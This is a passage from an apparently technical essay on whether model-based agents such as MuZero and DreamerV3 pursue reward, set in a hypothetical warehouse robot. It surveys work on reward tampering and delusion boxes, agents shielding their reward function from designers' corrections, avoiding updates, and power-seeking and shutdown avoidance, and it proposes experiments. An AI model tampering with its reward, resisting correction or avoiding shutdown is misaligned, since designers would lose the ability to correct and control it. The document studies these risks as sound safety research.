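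This is a single-author preprint with three runs per condition and small tasks, so the failure may not carry over to larger agents. Still, if someone swaps a Dreamer robot's predictor and the robot ignores the charger after more training in imagination, the new predictor may be working correctly and the actor may have failed to learn from it. Training a copy of the actor by imitation would help to distinguish a persistent aim from an unreliable update.

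In MuZero, the lag would come from the value network. After a swap, the search would add up the new predicted rewards along each path but still use the old value network to score the path's end. The robot would go to a charger three steps away, but if the charger were 100 steps away, it would go to the north pad, which the value network still rates highly. This test can't be run on chess or Go, where MuZero has no trained reward predictor.

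The reverse experiment freezes the reward predictor and changes the environment. In *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026), a DreamerV3 robot adapts to altered dynamics without receiving any reward. Only the transition model learns, while the encoder and reward predictor stay frozen, so the old predictor guides the new behaviour. If that predictor had wrongly learned to predict reward for lamps, the robot would learn new ways of reaching lamps.

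### The tests on one robot

A swap also fails if the latent state never recorded the difference that the new reward depends on, such as the colour of the crates. If half the crates are blue and only blue ones now earn a reward of 1, the new predictor can do no better than output 0.5 for every crate. The robot will keep delivering both red and blue crates, which looks as if it pursues crates in general. One can check for this by testing whether the new predictor gives different outputs for red and blue crates on recordings it has not trained on. A robot that had explored as Plan2Explore does might have recorded the colour, since its training did not favour one task.

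None of these experiments distinguishes between all three answers in a single model-based agent. LoCA doesn't separate the cue from the reward, the CoinRun experiments used agents without a world model, and Plan2Explore replaced the actor and critic along with the predictor. Researchers could run a combined test on the warehouse robot.

An experimenter freezes a MuZero robot trained with the lamp and places it at a junction with a crate on its forks. A dark, empty pad is five steps away in one direction, and a view of a lit pad with no crate on it is five steps away in another. The charger, which has neither a crate nor a lamp, is in a third direction. The experimenter then retrains only the reward predictor, so that its output for the charger rises in stages from 0 while its other outputs stay the same. The distances are short so that a search of 50 simulations has a fair chance of reaching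 all three.

A robot that pursues predicted reward should turn to the charger roughly when the charger's predicted return exceeds the others. The visit counts show whether the search tried that direction. If the search has tried the charger and the charger's predicted return is the highest, but the robot never turns, it must be acting on its policy network or its old values. With DreamerV3, the experimenter must retrain the actor after each stage while holding the altered predictor fixed, and should try imitation as well as the usual update.

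With the charger's output back at 0, the same robot has to choose between the dark pad and the lit one. If it puts its crate on the dark pad, its original predictor tracked crates, or something closer to crates than the lamp is. If it drives to the lit view, the experimenter can compare the predictor's outputs for the two places to see whether the robot's preference for the lamp comes from the predictor or the value network.

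## Ask what the agent would do if it could alter its own reward

In every test so far, the warehouse robot had no access to the equipment that produces its reward. A program computes the reward from the reading of a camera above the pad, and the robot's networks train on that number. If the robot can cover the lens or rewrite the program, it can raise its reward without moving a crate, which is called reward tampering. Most of the theory about reward tampering concerns idealised agents that plan far better than MuZero or Dreamer, so it applies to these agents only where the reward they receive affects their actions in the same way.

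### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a world that contains a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a small program $d$. The box runs this program on the true observation $o^e_t$, and the agent receives $o_t = d(o^e_t)$. The agents are modelled on AIXI and consider every computable environment that fits their history. Ring and Orseau compare four such agents, each of which values something different.

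| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward that arrives with each observation | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum of 1 |
| Goal seeker | Observations that satisfy its goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations directly |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to feed itself an easily predicted sequence |
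| Knowledge seeker | Observations that rule out as many possible environments as possible | Not consistently, because it learns little from a sequence it wrote itself |

The argument for the reinforcement learner compares two bounds. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects in a world with a box it doesn't use. Using the box is worth more than $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if a world without a box would pay the full reward. So the agent starts using the box at the latest when

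$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work earns 0.5 per step, the agent starts using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure of it, but if honest work earns 0.9, it may wait until it is 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this certain, and they present most of their results as "arguments" rather than proofs.

The goal seeker and the prediction seeker can't see the world when they use the box, because they have to replace their observations. The reinforcement learner can replace only its reward and still see the world. The warehouse robot can do the same, because it sees through its forward-facing camera and loses nothing by covering the one above the pad.

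Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and overwrite the agent's program. In a simple case, the only alternative to the original program is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and receives no reward. The best reinforcement learner then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its program intact, because it can already give itself the maximum reward at every step and would get less only if it lost its program.

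### Utility over the inferred state

One response is to stop valuing the signal. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, defines an agent's utility over the state of the environment as the agent's own learned model infers it. If $h$ is the history of observations and actions, $q$ the learned model and $z$ a possible state of that model, then

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

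The function $u_q$ scores each possible state, and the agent averages the scores, weighted by the probability its model assigns to each state. Taping a photograph over a lens changes what the agent sees, but if its model includes the photograph, the probability that a crate is on the pad doesn't change, and neither does the expected utility.

Hibbard works through two small examples. In the first, the agent cares about a true-or-false variable that it observes directly. The environment redraws this variable at random every fourth step and doesn't change it in between. The agent earns 1 whenever its guess, made one step earlier, matches the variable. It also has a switch that replaces its observation with any value it likes. With the switch off, it predicts three steps out of four with certainty and guesses the fourth, for an average of $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.875$. With the switch always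 on, it can't track the variable and averages 0.5, so it leaves the switch off. In the second example, the agent can't observe the variable it cares about and has to infer it from two others. The usual sequence has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, so an agent that blinds itself becomes less and less sure of the variable's value.

Both agents avoid deluding themselves because scoring well requires good estimates, which require observations. Hibbard notes that this reason doesn't apply in a deterministic environment, where an agent with an accurate model can work out the state without observing it. His proof also covers only the examples. The designers also have to describe what they care about in a way that matches a variable in the learned model, which is Wentworth's pointers problem again. Hibbard illustrates this with a utility of 1 when "John Smith is healthy", which requires the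 agent to find both John Smith and his health in its model.

Hibbard also proves that such an agent won't rewrite its own utility function, provided that it discounts the future at a constant rate, that the environment can't read or change its program, and that it modifies itself only for a strict improvement. The agent judges the rewrite by its current utility function, and a future self with other aims would do no better by that measure. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives a human parallel. He doesn't take up methamphetamine, because his model of the world predicts that he would stop valuing his health and his family, which he values now. He adds that the method needs an accurate model. Mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer, for example, is a simpler problem than wireheading, which means stimulating one's own reward directly and is named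 after rats that pressed a bar to send current into their brains.

In Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), as *Model-based Utility Functions* describes it, the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and learns from what it observes how much weight to give each. Suppose the robot gives a weight of 0.9 to "the crate is on the pad" and 0.1 to "the camera reads 'crate on the pad'". Delivering a crate scores 1 under both, and covering the lens scores 1 only under the second, so delivering is worth 1 and covering 0.1. The robot therefore delivers the crate, even though it hasn't ruled out that the reading is what matters. The hard part is deciding what counts as evidence. If a high reading counts as evidence that people are satisfied, the robot can produce that evidence itself.

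### Which routes to reward an agent has reason to use

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) ask whether tampering would help the agent under each of these proposals. In what they call reward function tampering, the agent changes the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains that program. In input tampering, the agent changes the information the program receives, for instance by covering the lens.

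Their tool is the causal influence diagram, a graph of what affects what. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises and circles for everything else. Solid arrows mark causal influence, and dotted arrows into a decision mark what the agent knows when it decides. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if a directed path runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. In the warehouse one such path is

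$$\text{robot's action} \to \text{state of the lens} \to \text{camera reading} \to \text{reward}.$$

The agent has no reason to interfere if the path is missing, and it may have none even if the path exists, since the effect along it could be zero.

Rewriting the reward function pays because the agent expects to collect whatever the new function gives. Everitt and colleagues credit Schmidhuber with the remedy: the agent scores its imagined future with the reward function it has now. If $\Theta_t$ stands for the reward function in force at time $t$, and $k$ is the present, the objective changes from

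$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\text{to}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

This agent gains nothing from having a more generous reward function later, but it may still care which function it will have, because that function will determine its later actions. If it plans with this in mind, it has reason to protect its present function, even from the designers' corrections. If it plans as though it will always act on its present function, it has no such reason. Everitt and colleagues call these agents "TI-considering" and "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for time inconsistency, the tendency to reverse one's own plans when one's objective changes.

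Three kinds of agent behave differently in a gridworld where the task is to push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. The initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. It is corrected if the agent walks past the user, and the agent can also change it directly by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary reward maximiser uses the tiles to get both rocks and diamonds rewarded, then collects both. An agent that protects its present reward function avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function neither seeks out nor avoids the user. It passes him, has its function corrected, and collects diamonds.

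The results depend on up to three conditions. The reward function is *private* if it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It is *uninformative* if knowing it doesn't help predict how the world will change. It is *state-based* if the reward at a given moment depends on the state of the world then, and not on which reward function is in force.

| Agent | What Everitt and colleagues show | Conditions |
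|---|---|---|
| Maximises received reward | It may have reason to change its reward function | Fails if the function already gives every state the maximum |
| Uses its present reward function and plans for later changes to it | Its only reason to influence the function is to preserve it | Private, uninformative, state-based |
| Uses its present reward function and ignores later changes | It has no reason to influence the function | Private, state-based |
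| Tries to infer the intended reward function from the user's data | Its only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative | The same three conditions, applied to the data |
| Uses the reward function that would have resulted had it followed a fixed, safe policy | Its only reason to influence the actual function is to make it more informative about that hypothetical one | Private, uninformative, state-based |
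| Maximises received reward and can affect the sensors | It may have reason to tamper with the inputs | None |
| Gets reward that depends on its whole history | Some reward function exists that avoids input tampering | Some deterministic policy reliably does the task |
| Gets reward for its beliefs and plans for later changes to its predictive model | It may have reason to preserve that model | Fixed reward function, private model |
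| Gets reward for its beliefs and ignores later changes to its predictive model | It has no reason to influence that model | Fixed reward function, private model |

The conditions can fail in ordinary ways. If others can read the agent's reward function, it isn't private, and the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent that wants more informative data might interrogate the user. The history-based result is true but of little use as it stands, because the function used to prove it rewards only following one particular policy, and it would be easier to program that policy directly.

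The last two rows develop Hibbard's idea. A belief state summarises everything relevant in the agent's history, and the agent gets reward for being in certain belief states. Changing the predictive model can change what the beliefs mean. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and a later model represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that depends on the first number will then favour the opposite behaviour although nothing in the world has changed. An agent that plans for such changes, unlike one that ignores them, has reason to resist further training of its model or to get its reward function rewritten to match.

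Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based reward solves the input problem only if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs accurately. Otherwise the agent can get high reward by entering belief states that the function misreads. The beliefs must also contain the relevant fact, so the observations have to reveal it at least sometimes. Their second gridworld meets this requirement. The agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, but its view starts clear and it can remove the fakes. A model trained to predict these observations does better if it keeps track of the real diamonds.

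### Where MuZero and Dreamer fit

MuZero resembles the case in the last row of the table. Its reward predictor reads a latent state, and Everitt and colleagues cite the MuZero paper for the idea that a network's internal state can serve as a belief state. MuZero's search scores every imagined move with its current networks and assumes that those networks will also choose the later moves.

This changes an entry in the opening table, where a robot that pursues predicted reward and can rewrite its own reward predictor sets the output to the maximum. To do that, the robot would have to value the rewritten predictor's future output. MuZero's search scores imagined states only with the present predictor, and rewriting that predictor doesn't put any crate on the pad or change the camera's reading. If an accident set the output to the maximum for every latent state, all paths would score the same,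 and the policy network's learned action probabilities would decide the robot's moves.

MuZero's value network is more sensitive to later changes in the reward, because it learns from what happened after each recorded position. Suppose the robot gets software updates at the charger, and each one changes the reward so that its old skills earn less for a while. The recordings then show low returns after visits to the charger, and the value network learns to rate the charger poorly. The robot could come to avoid updates without planning to protect its goal. Everitt and colleagues mention analyses suggesting a similar split among model-free agents, in which some variants of Sarsa take such changes into account and Q-learning ignores them.

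The more important difference is that in the belief-based proposals, the designers define success in terms of the agent's beliefs, while MuZero and DreamerV3 train their reward predictors to match the number they received, whatever produced it. The reward function they learn over latent states therefore picks up every fault of the camera for as long as training continues.

### Two explanations of the same reward

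Recordings from a working camera fit both the crate model, in which the reward comes from the crate being on the pad, and the reading model, in which it comes from the camera's reading. If the lens is covered and the pad is empty, the reward is 1, and if the camera fails over a loaded pad, the reward is 0. Both results refute the crate model. Nothing can refute the reading model as long as the reading sets the reward. If a worker notices the trick and sets the reward to 0 by hand, that refutes only the version of the reading model that stops at the camera, and the agent can conclude that the reward is the number finally sent. This is why Cohen and colleagues expect an advanced agent to intervene in how its reward reaches it.

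The agent doesn't have to believe the reading model to act on it. It only has to consider the model likely enough to be worth a test. Suppose each shift starts with an empty pad and the nearest crate is 40 steps away. With a discount of 0.99, fetching it is worth 66.9. Covering the lens takes 5 steps and is worth 95.1 if the reading model is true. If it is false, the robot has wasted 10 steps by the time it sets off for the crate, which leaves 60.5. Let $q$ be the probability it gives the reading model. Over a single shift the test pays if

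$$95.1\,q + 60.5\,(1-q) > 66.9,$$

which means that $q$ has to exceed about 18%. If the robot plans over 100 shifts and counts them equally, it pays for the failed test once but gains 28.2 in every shift if the test succeeds. A probability of about 0.2% is then enough.

Cohen's argument for catastrophe from advanced agents makes six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent: it generates hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a human does, weighs the costs and benefits of learning sensibly, has no overwhelming initial bias towards the crate model, can find a test that requires little sacrifice, has some way of securing its reward, and can beat people who try to stop it. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen gives a 10% chance that the assumption about hypotheses fails for at least one in twenty of the extremely advanced agents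 that people would run without trying to avoid his assumptions. He also gives a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent run by such people breaks at least one of the six. He says he tilted all these figures towards optimism.

The objection Cohen takes most seriously is close to Turner's, that agents don't try to maximise reward and so won't wonder where it comes from. He answers with an agent that keeps getting new video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to use the early rewards to work out what produces reward, and then do that. His critics replied that people play new games by relying on expectations about what counts as success and revising them. Cohen thinks this amounts to the same thing when reward measures success. He also rejects an analogy with people, who don't try to maximise their dopamine. He says this would be evidence only if people were pure reinforcement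 learners, and that innate drives such as sexual attraction show they are not.

The video game argument is persuasive for an agent that has to find out its task while acting. It doesn't fit MuZero or DreamerV3 well, since each trains for a long time on a task with a fixed reward function. Neither takes received reward as an input when it acts, so reward affects their networks only through training.

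They also lack the two competing models that would give them a reason to run a test. MuZero has a single reward predictor and a deterministic dynamics function. If two explanations fit the data, the predictor still gives one output for the covered lens, and the search uses that output as if it were certain. A trained MuZero may have the reading model, the crate model, or a mixture, but it can't plan an experiment to tell them apart. DreamerV3's world model samples from several possible next states, but it doesn't keep several hypotheses about what the reward is given for, and its exploration comes from randomness in the policy. An agent with an ensemble of reward predictors would be closer to Cohen's. It might cover the lens to see what happened if it sought out disagreement among the predictors, but it would avoid doing so if it were pessimistic.

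### The robot covers the camera once

Suppose the robot covers the camera by accident during training, without ever planning to. It lifts a sheet of brown packing card, the card catches on the camera's bracket, and the camera registers the card as a crate. For 200 steps, until a worker pulls the card down, the robot receives reward 1 although the pad is empty. The card hangs low enough to be in view of the robot's own camera.

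The reward predictor has to fit these 200 steps. If the latent state doesn't record the card, the predictor can't tell these steps from other views of an empty pad. If the recordings contain 10,000 such views, including these 200, its best output for each is 0.02, which hardly changes the robot's behaviour. If the latent state does record the card, the predictor can learn to output 1 for a card on the bracket and 0 for an ordinary empty pad. Either way, the training loss treats the 200 rewards as correct, so a predictor that tracked only the crate's position would be wrong in all 200 steps. Training therefore pushes it away from the answer the designers wanted.

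The dynamics function has only one example from which to learn that raising the card under the bracket leads to the covered lens. MuZero trains on stretches of five predicted steps, so only five starting points in the recording lead across the moment when the card catches. In those stretches, the error in predicted reward passes back through the dynamics function and trains the latent state to record the card, which nothing had trained it to do before. DreamerV3's latent state may record the card without any help from reward, because its decoder is trained to reconstruct the camera image. But a thin sheet takes up few pixels, and reconstruction tends to lose small objects.

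The value network determines whether the robot will want to do it again from further away. Take a robot with the card five steps from the bracket and a crate 40 steps away, and keep the discount at 0.99. Fetching the crate is worth 66.9. In the recording, the ten steps after the card caught delivered rewards worth 9.6 together. MuZero adds the stored search value for the tenth step, which came from networks that knew nothing of the trick and expected to fetch a crate, so it is still 66.9. The training target for the moment of covering is

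$$9.6 + 0.904 \times 66.9 = 70.1,$$

which is worth 66.6 five steps earlier. Fetching the crate is still very slightly better. If MuZero then recomputes the stored search values with its updated networks, the target rises to $9.6 + 0.904 \times 70.1 = 72.9$, worth 69.4 from five steps away, and covering the lens wins. This assumes that the networks fit their targets exactly, which is generous for an event that happened once.

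The search also has to try the move. If the policy network gives an action a probability of 0.05, the search can run all 50 simulations without trying it, and lifting packing card towards a camera may have a much lower probability than that. During training, random noise at the root makes the search more likely to try such moves. Once one search has tried the move and given it a high value, the policy network learns to favour it. Each repetition then adds as many as 200 more rewarded steps to the recordings.

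DreamerV3 can learn to cover the lens without repeating the accident in the warehouse. Its imagined trajectories start from recorded situations, including the ones just before the card caught. If the world model predicts the covered lens and the reward predictor gives it 1, the actor learns the behaviour in imagination, and the trained policy then carries it out without using any prediction. Dreamer 4 learns from recordings of people, so it would encounter a rewarded covered lens only if a person had covered the lens in a recording and the annotations had counted that as a success. Its penalty for departing from the players' behaviour would also discourage covering the lens. Cohen's essay exempts two kinds of agents from his objections to current safety proposals: those tightly bound to a policy that imitates people, and myopic agents, which optimise only for the near future. A myopic warehouse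 robot wouldn't prepare to cover the lens if the reward came too many steps later.

The robot that has learned this trick doesn't yet pursue the reward signal itself. Its predictor has learned to expect reward from two scenes, a crate on the pad and a card on the bracket. If someone gave the robot a cable that could send the reading "crate on the pad" directly, it would have no reason to use the cable, since nothing in its data connects the cable with reward. It might come to respond to the signal in general if it had got reward in many ways, with cards, photographs and cables, so that the reading was the only thing they had in common, and if its latent state recorded that reading. Byrnes expects a planner to acquire at most a weak drive for its own reward signal, which fits this account of gradual learning.

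### If the camera was never covered in training

Without the accident, the predictor's output for a covered lens is an extrapolation. If the predictor relies on the crate's position, it outputs about 0, and neither search nor imagination gives the robot any reason to touch the camera. If it relies on some brown, box-shaped patch near the pad, it may output 1 for a card on the bracket, even though it was never trained on that view. The robot would then cover the lens because its predictor mistook the card for a crate. This is model exploitation, although it looks like tampering, and it would occur even if the camera had been switched off.

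If the accident happens after training ends, the frozen robot receives 200 rewards, but no network learns from them, and the next day it fetches crates as before. The robot is now closest to the belief-based agent that ignores changes to its model, because its reward function over latent states is fixed. Its designers get the benefit that Everitt and colleagues describe, along with the condition attached to it. The frozen predictor can't learn to predict reward for the covered lens, but it also can't stop predicting reward for glare on the wet floor. Continued training would correct the glare error after one visit that gave less reward than predicted, but it would also teach the robot the trick with the card after one accident. Both changes come from training on the received reward, so designers who want only the correction have to notice the tampering and deal with the recordings. They could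 set the 200 rewards to 0 before training on them, much as Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues blanked out outdated rewards.

Everitt and colleagues leave it to later work to test their claims on trained agents in environments where tampering is possible, and they point to REALab, a 2020 framework for such experiments. A version of their gridworld with fake diamonds would be enough to test MuZero and Dreamer. An experimenter could train one copy of the agent with the tampering tiles walled off, a second with the tiles open, and a third with the tiles walled off except for one forced visit. They could then freeze all three, remove the walls and count visits to the tiles to see how much a single accidental visit changes the agent's behavior. The reward function should have its own camera, as the warehouse pad does. In the original gridworld, the agent and the reward function share one view, so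 a fake diamond may fool the agent too, and a visit to the tiles wouldn't show whether the agent was pursuing the reward or thought it had found a diamond.

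## Check whether claims about convergent goals apply

The robot that covers its camera learned one trick that its training happened to reward. Instrumental convergence is a broader claim about agents whose goals we don't know. Its best-known mathematical support is a theorem about agents that act optimally in a known environment. MuZero and Dreamer plan or train in a latent model and at best act optimally in that model, so the theorem applies first to the model, and to the warehouse only as far as the model matches it.

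### What the theorem covers

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, fix an environment and vary its reward function, which gives a number to every state. They start with one reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way. One action "tends to be optimal" compared with another if, for every starting reward function, at least as many shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second.

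The proof uses a symmetry. Each policy can be described by how often it visits each state, with later visits discounted. If swapping some pairs of states turns every set of visit frequencies available after action $a'$ into one available after action $a$, then swapping the rewards of those states turns any reward function that favours $a'$ into one that favours $a$. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour $a$ as favour $a'$. The result holds for every discount factor, provided that the agent can reach the states that follow the two actions only by taking one of them now.

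The argument requires less symmetry for agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time. These agents tend not to settle permanently in any particular state if they could settle in others. An agent that is switched off stays off, so it has to avoid shutdown to settle anywhere else. In Pac-Man, most reward functions favour steering away from a nearby ghost, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

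Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to do well from there across many goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V_R^*$ is the best achievable value under the reward function $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent can no longer influence it, and the fraction keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

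An action that leads to a state with more power isn't necessarily optimal for more goals. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of goals. The first action keeps three final states available, but the second is a better way to reach two of them, so the first is optimal only when the third state is the best.

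The theorems assume finitely many states, full observation, rewards that depend on the state, and an optimal agent. Turner and colleagues caution that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

### One junction, three latent models

The warehouse robot stands at a junction with one parking bay to the left and three rooms to the right. All four are equally far away, and the robot can't leave whichever one it enters. It gets no reward until it arrives, and then it receives that place's reward at every step. If we draw the four rewards independently from the same distribution, each place has the highest reward in a quarter of cases, so going right is best for three quarters of goals.

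The robot plans with latent states, though, and its encoder may divide up the warehouse differently. If the three rooms never differed in reward or in the best action during training, the encoder may map them all to one latent state. It may also keep apart three routes to the parking bay, so that the bay appears as three different ends. Drawing a reward for each end in the latent model gives these results:

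| Latent model | Ends on the left | Ends on the right | Goals for which right is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the warehouse | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Merges the three rooms | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Keeps three routes to the bay apart | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |

With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the right-hand side has a power of 3/4 in the first row and 1/2 in the second. In the third row, both sides have a power of 3/4.

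We can also count goals over rooms, since the designers' goals are about rooms rather than latent states. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 10, 5, 2 and 0 to the four ends, which are the bay on the left and the three rooms on the right. Going right is best in the 18 that put the 10 in one of the rooms. Now suppose we freeze an encoder that merges the rooms, and train a new reward predictor on recordings that visit each room equally often. For the rooms, the predictor can only output their average reward. If the bay has the 5, that average is 4, so the robot goes left, although one of the rooms has the 10. The robot goes right only when the bay has the 2 or the 0, which happens in 12 of the 24 assignments. A MuZero agent that kept training its encoder could learn to separate the rooms, because errors in predicted reward shape its latent state.

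Turner and colleagues describe a similar gap between an environment and what an agent knows of it. In one state, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. In a second state, one action leads to a third outcome, one leads to a fourth, and an astronomical number of others lead to a fifth. An optimal agent has more power in the second state, but an agent that learns by trying random actions has more usable power in the first, because it will almost certainly never find the two rare outcomes in the second. Turner has since written that the theorems are interesting as results about an agent's internal utility function over the concepts it plans with, not about optimal policies for a reward function. That interpretation fits MuZero better than the original one.

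It also makes the conditions harder to check. A latent state is a vector of numbers, and de Vries and colleagues found that MuZero produced different vectors for the same situation when observing it and when predicting it. Exact copies of one set of options inside another may be rare in such a model. Turner and colleagues leave approximate copies to future work.

### Agents that are not optimal

Neither MuZero's short search nor Dreamer's trained policy is optimal even in its own model. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. It covers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of each outcome. Such a procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes $A$ to a set $B$ if some fixed reshuffling turns every parameter that makes it favour $A$ into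 one that makes it favour $B$. If $n$ such reshufflings always produce different parameters, then at least $n$ times as many parameters favour $B$ as favour $A$.

Suppose Pac-Man can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple, and values these outcomes at 10, 5 and 0. Swapping the values of death and the cherry makes him go for the cherry, and swapping the values of death and the apple makes him go for the apple. Every goal that favours death therefore has two counterparts that favour survival, so at least two-thirds of the goals favour survival.

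The condition is so weak that it also covers procedures without goals. An agent that picks its first move at random in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge chooses one of the four moves other than "down" 80% of the time. Turner and Tadepalli count it as retargetable from "down" to the other four. An agent that always presses "down" isn't retargetable, because no parameter changes its behaviour.

They apply the retargetability condition to the whole training process, with the designers' reward function as the parameter. Plan2Explore is some evidence that Dreamer's training meets this condition, since a single world model supported walking, running and flipping once researchers supplied the rewards. But designers can't retarget training toward a difference that the latent state doesn't record, and they will struggle to retarget it toward an outcome that the agent never finds. Montezuma's Revenge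 is notoriously hard because agents struggle to find its rewards.

A frozen MuZero agent is less retargetable than the process that trained it. If its policy network rates an action so low that the search never tries it, no change to the reward predictor can make the agent choose that action, so for that choice it behaves like the agent that always presses "down".

### Goals that fit the training

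Training doesn't select goals at random from all possible reward functions, though the shuffling argument might suggest it does. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only the goals under which everything the agent did in training was optimal. In CoinRun, these include reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. The paper then places the agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or go on to states it has never visited.

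Take a goal in this set that favours shutting down. The agent can collect the reward for the shutdown state, $r_{\text{off}}$, only once, but it can return to some other state many times and collect $r_{\text{rec}}$ each time. Let $V$ be the discounted number of those visits, and suppose that it exceeds 1. If all rewards are at least 0 and shutting down is best, then

$$r_{\text{off}} \ge r_{\text{rec}}\,V > r_{\text{rec}}.$$

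If the two rewards are swapped, staying on is worth at least $r_{\text{off}}\,V$, which is more than the $r_{\text{rec}}$ that the agent would get for shutting down. The swap doesn't affect training, because the agent never visited either state during training. With $n$ such states available for swapping, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals favour staying on. For three states, this minimum is 3/4, the same as at the junction.

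The discount factor determines which states qualify. If the robot can reach a resting place after $k$ steps and stay there, then $V = \gamma^{k-1}/(1-\gamma)$. Any place up to 459 steps away qualifies at $\gamma = 0.99$, but only a place one step away qualifies at $\gamma = 0.5$.

MuZero's reward predictor is a good match for the "learned goal" in this argument, since it is a reward function fitted to the received rewards. The other assumptions fit less well. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, but one network with shared weights predicts the reward for every latent state, so training on familiar scenes also affects its outputs for unfamiliar ones. If the encoder represents a switched-off warehouse much like the dark, empty pad that never earned anything, the predictor will probably output about 0 for the warehouse.

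Claims about convergent goals also assume that the agent can't return to any state it visited in training. A robot that refuses to shut down in its usual warehouse can go back to delivering crates, so its learned rewards for crates would determine whether it refuses. A MuZero agent that has never recorded a shutdown may have no latent state for one, in which case its search can't evaluate whether to avoid it.

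### If the robot pursues crates

Turner has criticised the assumption that a goal can give each state a reward independent of the others. Designers reward features that an agent can observe, such as a touchdown in football or a solved Rubik's cube. If those rewards were shuffled among states, most of the resulting goals would follow no simple rule, and nobody would specify them.

Defining rewards over features can change the share of goals for which going right is best. Suppose the three rooms on the right hold one, two and three crates, the parking bay on the left holds none, and the reward is a fixed amount per crate that is equally likely to be positive or negative. Going right is best if the amount is positive and going left is best if it is negative, so the share is 1/2, even though there are still three ends on the right. If the bay held two crates, going right would be best for all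 of these goals, because the rooms on the right would include both the most crates and the fewest.

Once we know that the robot pursues crates, we no longer need the count. The amount per crate is positive, so the robot goes to the room with three crates. It will also keep its battery charged if a flat battery would prevent deliveries within its horizon. We can predict both from what we know about its goal and the warehouse.

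Whether such a robot would resist being switched off depends partly on how its designers record a shutdown. A crate that is already on the pad stays there after someone switches the robot off, and the overhead camera keeps reading "crate on the pad". At $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted return from that future is 100 whether the robot is on or off. But if the training data mark the shutdown as the end of an episode, DreamerV3's continue predictor learns to output 0 there, and the λ-return leaves out everything that follows. Dreamer is then trained as if the shutdown loses 100, even though the designers would lose nothing.

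In the theorem, the shutdown state's reward is drawn like any other state's, so the same convention changes the count. If the bay is a shutdown that always counts as 0, and each room's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, going right is best unless all three rooms have negative rewards. It is therefore best for 7/8 of goals. If rewards can't be negative, as in the warehouse, no goal favours a shutdown.

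### If it pursues a pattern or the prediction

A robot that pursues the lit-pad pattern has fewer uses for resources. It needs a working lamp, a clear view from the door side and enough charge to keep its camera on, but more crates or floor space won't help it. It has a stronger reason than the crate robot to stay on, since the pattern exists only while the robot is computing latent states. It may still be unable to act on that reason if its model doesn't represent a shutdown.

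Errors in the latent model can also create options that don't exist. Grimm and colleagues' four-room model contained diagonal moves that the real gridworld didn't allow. A warehouse robot with this kind of error might prefer a corridor because its model includes three exits when the real corridor has one. Choosing that corridor to keep more options open would gain the robot no real power. The clearest results about avoiding shutdown concern agents that value the distant future almost as much as the present. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that model errors can cause the largest wrong rankings at those same discount factors.

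An agent that valued its reward predictor's output for its own sake would have reason to secure the predictor and its power supply and to prevent interference with the predictor. Cohen and colleagues expect similar behavior from an advanced agent that values its reward signal. MuZero's search doesn't value the predictor's output in this way, so the means that are useful to the agent depend on what its current predictor responds to.

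### Goals that fit any behaviour

Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, has pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. If the robot twitches at the junction all day, the twitching is optimal under a function that gives 1 to the exact sequence of movements it made and 0 to every other sequence. If such functions count as goals, we can't predict anything about an agent from the fact that it maximises a goal.

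Convergence also disappears for goals of this kind. Suppose the robot chooses one of four commands at each of five steps in a deterministic warehouse. Each first command leaves $4^4 = 256$ possible histories. This holds even for a command that switches the motors off, if the log keeps recording the commands the controller issues. Because no first command leaves more histories than another, none is best for more than a quarter of randomly drawn goals.

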